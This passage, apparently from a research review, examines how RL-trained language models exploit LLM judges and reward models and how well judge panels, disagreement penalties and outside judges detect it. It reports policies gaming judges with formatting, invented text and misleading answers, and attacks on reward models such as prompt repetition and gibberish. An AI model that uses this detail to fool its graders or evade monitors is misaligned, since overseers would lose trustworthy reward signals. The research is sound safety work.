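Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs. After policies were trained against it, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on the training questions, but still only 35% to 36% on new ones. Among the wrong answers that an untrained policy gave occasionally, more than 20% of those the grader accepted became the policy's final answer, compared with 0.5% of those it rejected.

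This is strong evidence that training selects errors a grader accepts every time, even when those errors share no visible pattern. It also means a flag's recall could fall sharply on the training questions but hardly change on new ones.

Errors with a recognizable pattern spread further. Of the extra acceptance of wrong answers, 9% carried over to new questions when only one judge approved the answers and 26% when all the judges did. When a grader rewarded long wrong answers, 67% of the effect carried over. These policies were trained with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one run without the penalty, a policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, and its judge accepted it.

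False rejections spread more widely than most false accepts. To teach the policies to abstain, Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of an untrained policy's answers. One of these judges rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy trained on it then declined to answer questions about 98% of the former capitals it could previously name, although none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the declined questions correctly.

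They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers, using a more lenient grader. The policy declined 5% of the other former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected.

A panel of judges did not prevent this loss. The majority vote of five judges, made equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the resulting policies declined to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too.

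Running the judge repeatedly on the policy's outputs would not reveal the loss either. "I don't know" receives a fixed reward, so the judge gives no verdict that could change between runs.

Yue and Vance also tested a reward that used no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the real answer key. They declined to answer for only 9% and 11% of the former capitals they had known.

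The researchers fixed this key in advance, so the policy could not change it by becoming more consistent. The key was still wrong where the untrained policy was confidently wrong. For one policy on one dataset, answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 samples agreed, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the correct answers. Raising the required agreement to 27 samples closed the gap, but choosing that number requires some labelled questions.

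### When these errors appear

The timing varies greatly between experiments. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 combinations. None of the judges saw a reference answer. The table gives results for the smaller policy (0.5 billion parameters). Onset is the step at which the false-accept rate had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

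| Judge | False-accept rate at the start | Onset | False-accept rate, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | step 14 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | step 17 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | step 49 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | step 19 | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | step 23 | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | step 13 | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | step 17 | 89% |

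Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Across the 12 combinations, false-accept rates rose less for judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. Size alone did not predict the outcome well across families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended with false-accept rates anywhere from 47% to 89%. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to fool the judge. Two planned comparisons suggested that it does not, but 12 combinations were too few to settle the question.

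No combination raised average accuracy on new questions by more than 4 points. With correct answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no clear gain, so the judge may not be the cause of the smaller policy's lack of progress.

The errors that fooled the judges were ordinary. One problem asks for the total of 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy set out every step correctly but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer. Wang classified 220 answers that fooled the judges and found that 127 took the wrong approach to the problem and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. A policy can make such errors without discovering any unusual text, which may help explain why they became common so early.

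Exploitation can also appear late and rarely. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 GRPO runs with four policies and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, a factual benchmark, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. The judge's scores stayed flat for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the policy's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

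On 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge's score was lower, at 31.3%, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the correct answer. By this rough measure, 85% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong. The policy had started using headings, bullet points, bold text and invented background sections. The other 15 runs showed nothing similar. Su later switched to a shorter judge prompt at temperature 0 and saw no recurrence, but exploitation had been too rare for this to show that the new prompt prevented it.

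Chance affects the result even when the set-up stays the same. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The false-accept rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

Difficult problems make exploitation more likely. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on problems that the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, not on those it had solved five to seven times. When few answers in a group are correct, the reward for a falsely accepted answer is further above the group average, so GRPO reinforces that answer about 2.6 times as strongly as on the easier problems.

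The choice of penalty during training also affects accuracy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on GSM8K with a judge that saw the correct answer and gave scores from 1 to 5. Without any penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In these experiments, the policies filled their answers with needless brackets and formatting tags. With the usual penalty for drift, accuracy reached 55.5%. With gradient regularization, which penalizes the policy for settling where small parameter changes would greatly alter the reward, it reached 67.8%.

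### Measuring repeats directly

Su's study is the only one of these that repeated the judge's grading of a trained policy's outputs. GPT-4o graded each of the exploiting policy's responses five times. Between 95% and 97% of them got the same grade every time, and the overall SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%.

About 40 of the 150 SimpleQA responses were false accepts by the rough measure, and at most about 8 responses received different grades across the five runs. Even if all 8 were false accepts, the flag would have caught only about a fifth of the 40. The remaining errors were therefore mostly stable, but Su gives no repeat figures for the policy before training, so the study doesn't show whether training made them so.

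In several of the other studies, most or all of the judges could not contradict themselves on a repeat.

| Study | How the judge reached its verdict | Repeat flips on the trained policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Su | Text sampled with some randomness | Measured: 3% to 5% of responses over five runs |
| Zhou | Written score, accepted at 0.5 or more | Not measured; limited by the pass rate |
| Lyu and colleagues | No random sampling for five judges, some for two | Not measured; essentially impossible for the five |
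| Yue and Vance | Probability of "Yes", compared with a threshold | Essentially impossible |
| Wang | Relative scores of "Yes" and "No" | Essentially impossible |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Written score from 1 to 5 | Not measured |

A judge whose verdict comes from a fixed probability gives the same verdict every time it scores the same response, as a reward model does. Flagging verdicts that change on repeated runs therefore catches none of its errors, even before training. Training a policy against such a judge can make false accepts more common, but it cannot reduce the flag's recall, which is already zero.

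An alternative to repeating the judgment is to change how the response is presented, but it matters whether the change adds or removes structure. Su had GPT-4o add structure to responses without changing their content. On SimpleQA, this raised the scores of the other policies tested by 11 to 12 points, which confirms that the judge favoured formatting. The exploiting policy's score rose by 10 points on SimpleQA but fell by 4 on HotpotQA. Adding structure would therefore have been a poor way to expose that policy's errors, since it mostly raised scores. Removing structure would be a more direct test.

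The results of Ackermann and colleagues give some reason to expect that changing a response slightly can expose errors that judging the same response again would miss. In their experiment with a judge, the reward became more sensitive to small changes in the policy just as the policy began to exploit the judge. An error can therefore earn a high reward in one response but lose it when the response changes slightly. However, they varied the policy's parameters, not the wording of individual answers, so the result does not show which rewordings would expose errors. They also warn that their penalty could favour errors that keep their reward under small changes, which would be the hardest for a consistency flag to catch.

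## Can other judges catch the errors that one judge repeats?

A second judge can expose an error that the first judge repeats on every run, unless the second judge makes it too. Even judges from different companies share many of their errors on ordinary responses. During training, it also matters whether the second judge helps set the reward. Judges that played no part in the reward have often detected when a policy began to exploit the judge that set it, but in one experiment the policy's responses misled them too.

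### How a panel's error divides

Afrin and Shihab separate the error that averaging judges' scores removes from the error that remains. Suppose J judges score an output on a common scale, and each score equals true quality plus an error with variance s². Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. If r is not negative, we can treat each error as the sum of a shared part, with variance r·s², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)s².

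Averaging the scores leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the individual parts by J. The panel's average therefore has an error variance of

r·s² + (1 − r)s²/J = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

Subtracting the average from each score does the reverse. True quality and the shared part cancel, and only differences between the individual parts remain. If disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, its expected value is

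s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J.

The two quantities sum to s², so if the judges' errors stay the same size, any fall in disagreement means an equal rise in the error variance of the average. The table shows this for four judges with s = 1. Its last column divides s² by that error variance, which gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate.

| Error correlation r | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average | Equivalent independent judges |
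|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.2 |

From the first row to the last, disagreement falls by three-quarters, while the error variance that a policy can exploit more than doubles. Someone who tracked only disagreement would think the panel had become more reliable.

These figures are averages over many outputs, but a flag has to pick out the individual outputs that are misjudged. Disagreement can't do this if the judges are interchangeable and their errors are normally distributed, because the error of their average score is then statistically independent of how much they disagree. The panel would be no more likely to overrate an output the judges disagree on than one they agree on.

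Yet vote entropy did better than chance on the judging benchmarks described earlier, probably because items differ in difficulty. Every judge tends to make larger errors on a hard item, which increases both the disagreement and the chance of a wrong majority. A panel flag that works this way detects difficulty, and a bad answer that exploits a shared weakness may not look difficult to any judge.

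### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and all three judges overrated it by 5. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that no calculation on the judges' scores can measure a shared error without outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

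Outside evidence has errors of its own. If researchers treat a held-out judge's score as the truth, that judge's errors enter every comparison and look exactly like errors the whole panel shares. For example, if the panel's average has an error variance of 0.40 and the held-out judge has an unrelated error variance of 0.30, the panel will appear to have an error variance of 0.70.

Two outside measures can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, because only the panel's own error then appears in both comparisons. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this correction came within 0.002 of the true value. Real judges may not meet this condition. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.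 At least one of the judges must have judged quality poorly on those prompts.

### What selection does with the shared error

Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the optimizer's curse for panels. When best-of-n selection keeps the highest panel average among K answers, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, where v is the error variance of the panel's average and log is the natural logarithm. The bound assumes that the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, and it leaves out any constant that the panel adds to every answer to a prompt.

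With 16 answers, the bound is 1.49 for the first row of the table and 2.17 for the last. It grows slowly with K, so choosing from 256 answers instead of 16 raises it by only 41%. Raising the error correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the bound slightly more, about as much as going from 16 answers to 360. Adding judges helps little when the correlation is high. At r = 0.8, an unlimited number of judges would reduce v only from 0.85 to 0.80. At r = 0.2, it would halve v from 0.40 to 0.20.

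*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that, when policies are optimized with a drift penalty, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy optimized for the average of all possible reward models as the ensemble gains more randomly drawn ones. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so halving it takes four times as many. If the average is unbiased, the policy ends up as good as one trained on true quality, but otherwise it keeps the bias the models share.

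The drift-penalty formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a mistake adds 0.5 to a judge's score for a certain kind of bad answer, and the penalty τ is 0.1. If only one judge of five makes the mistake, the average score rises by 0.1, and optimization multiplies the odds of that answer by an extra factor of e¹ (about 2.7). If all five make it, the factor is e⁵ (about 148), and adding more judges with the same weakness doesn't reduce it.

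Afrin and Shihab also tried other ways of combining the five judges' scores in their test on school mathematics, mentioned earlier for its disagreement penalty. Taking the lowest score, or weighting judges by how their errors correlate, did no better than the penalty, and no rule reliably beat the plain average. At least one of the 32 candidates was correct for about 37% of the problems, but no rule selected a correct candidate for more than 11% of them.

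The gain from using more judges was modest. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overstated the winner's quality less, and this effect was clearer.

The bound covers a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the judges' errors stay centred on zero, with the same spread, whatever the search has already learned. Training undermines this condition because a policy that learns which answers the panel overrates will produce more of them. A trained policy can therefore exceed the bound, and Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover a policy that keeps adapting in this way.

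### How many errors real judges share

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' errors on pairs of responses with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which is the basis for the earlier figure of 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different providers made little difference among such models, since the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

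Kohli found a similar overlap in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right on about 94%.

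Kohli's counts also show how well a disagreement flag works on ordinary items. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. The other 681 items included about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong majority votes. Flagging every item with any dissent would therefore catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would flag more than two-thirds of all items, and the majority verdict would be correct on most of those.

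A low error correlation doesn't by itself make a second judge useful. Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation, 0.07, between frontier and open-weight models. The next table uses the study's average error rates and correlations to estimate how well each kind of second judge would flag the errors of a frontier judge that is wrong on 11% of pairs.

| Second judge | Its error rate | Error correlation | First judge's errors it contradicts | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs on which the first judge is wrong |
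|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 11% | 0.44 | 50% | 11% | 50% |
| An open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 57% | 35% | 18% |

The open-weight judge contradicts slightly more of the errors but raises three times as many warnings, most of them caused by its own mistakes. Unequal error rates also limit the correlation, which would be only about 0.49 even if the open-weight judge repeated every error of the frontier judge.

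Shared errors matter most when a judge makes them confidently, because training will probably favour those errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared prompted language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. The language models repeated 96.0% of one decision model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

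The two kinds of judge reach their verdicts in very different ways, but they still made many of the same mistakes. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions.

### Inside the reward or outside it

Putting several judges in the reward makes it harder for the policy to exploit one judge's quirk, but it also trains the policy to get every judge's approval. The limit derived earlier for two answer orders extends to panels. If the reward averages J yes-or-no verdicts and the average acceptance rate is m, the judges can disagree on at most a fraction J(1 − m) of the outputs. With three judges and an average acceptance rate of 98%, they can disagree on at most 6% of outputs, however many outputs are bad.

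Panels have failed in this way even under less pressure. In Zhou's most conservative run, three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers, although only one of them had set the reward. Yue and Vance's five-judge majority vote repeated the false rejections that its members shared.

No such limit applies to a judge outside the reward, because a high score from the rewarded judge doesn't force the outside judge's score to be high. Suppose two judges' errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation r. When one judge overrates an output by 2 points, the other overrates it by 2r points on average, which is 0.4 points at r = 0.2 and 1.6 at r = 0.8. Comparing the judges can detect only the remaining gap, which is 1.6 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second. The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues behaved much like the second case, since the outside models'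 scores rose about three-quarters as much as the selecting model's.

### When outside judges notice

Two experiments from 2026 tracked the verdicts of outside judges throughout training. Both used rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet for each response. In the first, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and scientific questions (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge supplied the reward, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses without contributing to the reward.

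Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge used in training had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three outside judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Results on a separate medical benchmark supported the outside judges' verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the policy's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

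In the second experiment, from *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's responses to unfamiliar medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

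Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rose. The trend is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap. The outside judge cost 20 times as much as the rewarded one, so such a monitor is affordable only because it runs rarely.

Neither experiment measures what share of a judge's errors outside judges would flag, because both treat the outside judges' verdicts as correct. An error that the outside judges also make counts as a success. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because one mistaken outside judge is enough to keep an error out of the count.

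Wang comes closer to measuring recall by using an answer key and a judge from another model family. Llama 3.2 3B re-scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 judges used in training. It accepted answers learned against the weakest Qwen judge barely more often than it usually accepts wrong answers. For answers learned against the two stronger judges, its false-accept rate rose by 7% to 36% of the gap between its usual rate and 100%. Part of that increase is spurious because the automatic grader had misread some correct answers as wrong.

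However, Llama's usual false-accept rate was 45% to 54%. Wang's figures therefore imply that it still accepted nearly half of the answers that the weakest judge had wrongly accepted, and up to about 70% of those that a stronger judge had wrongly accepted. Exploiting one judge may leave an outside judge as good as it was before, but the outside judge can still miss half of the errors.

### When outside judges approve

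*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which outside judges missed the problem. The researchers trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a larger gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results.

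Policies trained against judges that scored immediately reached the highest possible reward while the gold judge's scores fell, so comparing the two would have revealed a problem. When policies were trained against reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1, and found that they earned their high scores by misleading the judges. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to address the problem did not solve it.

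The same policy also misled GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, even though the benchmark used different prompts and compared responses in pairs. But the policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder questions, and policies based on two other models did worse with GPT-4.1.

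The gold judge may have missed the exploitation because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a judge of the same size on the scores alone, the gold judge did detect the exploitation. A judge trained on another's reasoning may therefore inherit its weaknesses, though this cannot explain why GPT-4.1 was also misled. On ordinary responses, the 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally, at 0.859 when trained with the reasoning and 0.851 without it. Agreement on ordinary responses may therefore reveal little about whether one judge will catch a policy trained against another.

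### What makes errors less shared

Using a judge from a different model family removes some biases. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,312 comparisons by judges from four open-weight families and found that each favoured responses from its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a judge from the policy's own family with one from another family avoids that preference. Wang's results suggest that this change can also help against errors learned from a weak judge. It helps much less against wrong answers that look right to most models, as the overlap between frontier judges shows.

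*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) finds that diversity among judges doesn't guarantee independent errors, so it recommends that developers test whether exploits of one judge in a panel transfer to the others.

Even strong judges can make different errors when they are asked different questions. After Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with the stronger reward judge, judges using the rubric preferred its responses to the original model's, but judges assessing overall quality without the rubric preferred the original's. The trained policy's responses covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, relevant and concise. Adding more judges with the same rubric would have hidden this problem, because it came from what the rubric left out.

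A reference answer helps when the judge relies on it instead of on whether a solution looks right. Zhou's judge got a similar benefit from solving the problem without seeing the policy's answer. But a reference doesn't help if the policy can get the judge to ignore it, and the judges in the experiments by Su and by Lyu and colleagues accepted wrong answers even when they were given the correct one. Where the task allows it, matching the final answer with a fixed rule avoids this weakness.

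A tool can be even more independent, because it doesn't form an impression of the response. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports on policies trained to operate computer applications. A judge's verdict on each attempt supplied the reward, and a rule-based check from the OSWorld benchmark scored the same attempts without affecting training. With CUAJudge as the judge, the pass rate by its verdicts rose 30.1 points over 75 training steps, but the pass rate by the rule-based check rose only 5.1, leaving 25 points of the apparent improvement unconfirmed. With two other judges, the unconfirmed part was 4.2 and 2.9 points.

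Rules have gaps too, but these are unlikely to be the same as a language model's gaps. For the same reason, Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing outside measures that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. This is easiest for tasks with a checkable result. For essays and advice, the available outside judges are mostly other language models, whose errors overlap the most.

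## What happens when consistency is built into the reward?

Instead of using disagreement as a warning, developers can build it into the reward. The usual proposal is to score each output with several judges and subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = average score − λ · spread of the scores,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the spread is either the variance or the standard deviation.

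### What the penalty blocks and what it leaves

Suppose a bad answer fools some of five judges, and each fooled judge overrates it by 5 points. In the table, the answer's true quality is zero and the reward subtracts half the variance (λ = 0.5).

| Judges fooled | Average score | Variance | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
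| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The plain average rewards all five kinds of error. The penalty removes the reward for errors that fool three judges or fewer, but an error that fools all five keeps its full 5 points. Good answers can lose reward too. An answer that deserves 2 points earns nothing if the judges' scores for it have a variance of 4.

The same formula also applies to one judge's repeated verdicts. If the judge accepts an output with probability p, its yes-or-no verdicts have variance p(1 − p), so with λ = 1 the reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p². An error the judge accepts half the time now earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, while one it accepts 98% of the time earns 0.96 instead of 0.98.

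Whether penalizing inconsistency helps depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward. In the earlier worked example of stable and unstable errors, the penalty raises the share of correct answers from 69% to 72% under mild optimization (τ = 1). Under stronger optimization (τ = 0.1), it almost eliminates the unstable errors but raises the total share of wrong answers from 8.8% to 10.7%, because the judge accepts stable errors slightly more reliably than correct answers and the penalty magnifies that difference.

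### Penalties on reward models

The best early evidence for the penalty comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used the gold-model design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, and the models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

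In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than single reward models' with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble's plain average still led to overoptimization, but subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average prevented it. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, and adding a weak drift penalty prevented it. A drift penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimization, which lowered the quality of the final policy.

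When the reward was the plain average, the ensemble's variance during PPO rose about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones. With the penalty and noisy labels, it rose by only about 20%. In this setup, disagreement grew alongside overoptimization, and the penalty suppressed most of that growth. The gold scores confirm that the penalized policies were better, which the low variance alone could not have shown.

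Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained their reward models on human preferences, found that subtracting the standard deviation made almost no difference. Differences in label noise may partly explain the contrast. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their five models were unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas errors in human preference data may follow patterns.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) replaces the ensemble with an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model. The estimate is high when the model's internal features for a response are unlike those in its training data. The paper's method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable reward function that the estimate allows. It chooses this worst case for the policy's average reward, which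 is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and people, AdvPO's summaries beat ordinary PPO's 75% of the time and lost 18%. On assistant dialogues, AdvPO won 31% and lost 20%, with the rest tied. The uncertainty estimate rose significantly during ordinary PPO but stayed stable under AdvPO. The ensemble's variance had similarly stayed stable under Coste and colleagues' penalty.

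### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Uncertainty can also determine which judge sets the reward. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to compare pairs of responses and to estimate how unfamiliar each pair was. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judged the pair instead.

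The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models that includes pairs with misleading differences in style. The last column shows accuracy when the same number of comparisons, chosen at random, are sent to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
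| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Selecting comparisons by uncertainty clearly beats selecting them at random. On the easier RewardBench, sending 42.5% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% that DeepSeek-R1 achieved alone.

When the small model is confidently wrong, its mistake enters the reward uncorrected. On RM-Bench, with 44.1% of comparisons sent to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was still 6.2 points below DeepSeek-R1's own, and the whole gap came from comparisons on which the small model was confident. In mathematics the gap was 12.2 points. Lowering the threshold would correct some of these errors but require more calls to DeepSeek-R1.

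Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% when no comparisons were sent to a better judge, 28.9% when 6.6% or 9.0% were sent, and 29.8% when 18.3% were sent. When the comparisons to send were chosen at random, the win rate was between 26.5% and 28.5%. These differences are small, and some of the variation must be chance, since sending a random 6.4% of comparisons to the better judge appeared to make the policy worse.

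The policy isn't penalized for uncertainty here, but training may still favour errors that the small model makes confidently. If DeepSeek-R1 rejects the bad answers it sees, only those it never sees still earn a high reward. The final win rates don't show whether such errors became more common during training.

### Training a policy to seek disagreement

Disagreement can also help repair a judge. A policy trained to produce disagreement will generate examples of the judge's errors, which developers can add to the judge's training data.

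Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) call their version Adv-RM in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. An attacking policy earns reward for responses that a target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The target model's score must also exceed the average score it gives an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human annotators agreed that the response the model scored highly was the worse one in 100% of the pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron-4 340B. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation.

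Llama 405B, a held-out language model, recognized only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, compared with 99% and 82% of those on the other two. Llama-Nemotron is also built on a Llama model, so it and Llama 405B may share the weakness.

Disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's responses. The stronger correlation is expected in part, because the search produces much more extreme disagreement than ordinary sampling does. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement is a useful sign of a bad response, but that small differences in disagreement are weak evidence of quality.

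To repair the reward model they had attacked, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 attacks to its training data as losing responses and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than the model they started from for two to three times as many steps as usual, although their best quality improved only slightly. The repaired model could still have errors because, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, the method can miss a bad response if all the reward models score it highly.

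Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, set up the search as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A "Leader" model answers a prompt, then a "Follower" reads that answer and writes an alternative. The Follower earns reward when five preference models disagree about which answer is better, and the Leader when they agree.

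Before this training, disagreement among the five models was a moderately good flag for errors. The variance of their predictions had an AUROC of 0.670 on 37,614 ordinary comparisons, with gold labels from a language model. Training the two players raised the mean variance on the comparisons they produced from 0.0051 to 0.0139.

Formenti and colleagues also report enough to estimate a flag's recall before and after training. They set a threshold that flags the 10% of the untrained players' comparisons with the highest variance.

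| | Untrained players | Trained players |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons the ensemble gets wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Wrong and flagged | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Wrong and not flagged | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Recall of the flag | 13% | 49% |

Recall nearly quadrupled because training rewarded the Follower for producing the disagreement that the flag detects. Training a policy to win the judges' approval should have the opposite effect. The search also produced far fewer unflagged errors, so it is a poor way to find mistakes that the models share. The trained players' answers may also have been easier to compare, which would explain part of the fall in errors. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the errors they found makes the preference models more robust.

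The Leader's results are mildly encouraging for rewards based on agreement. The Leader was trained only to avoid disagreement, with a penalty for drift. Even so, the judge that supplied the gold labels preferred its answers to those of two policies trained directly on preferences, 55% of the time against one and 51% against the other.

### Does a more repeatable judge make a better reward?

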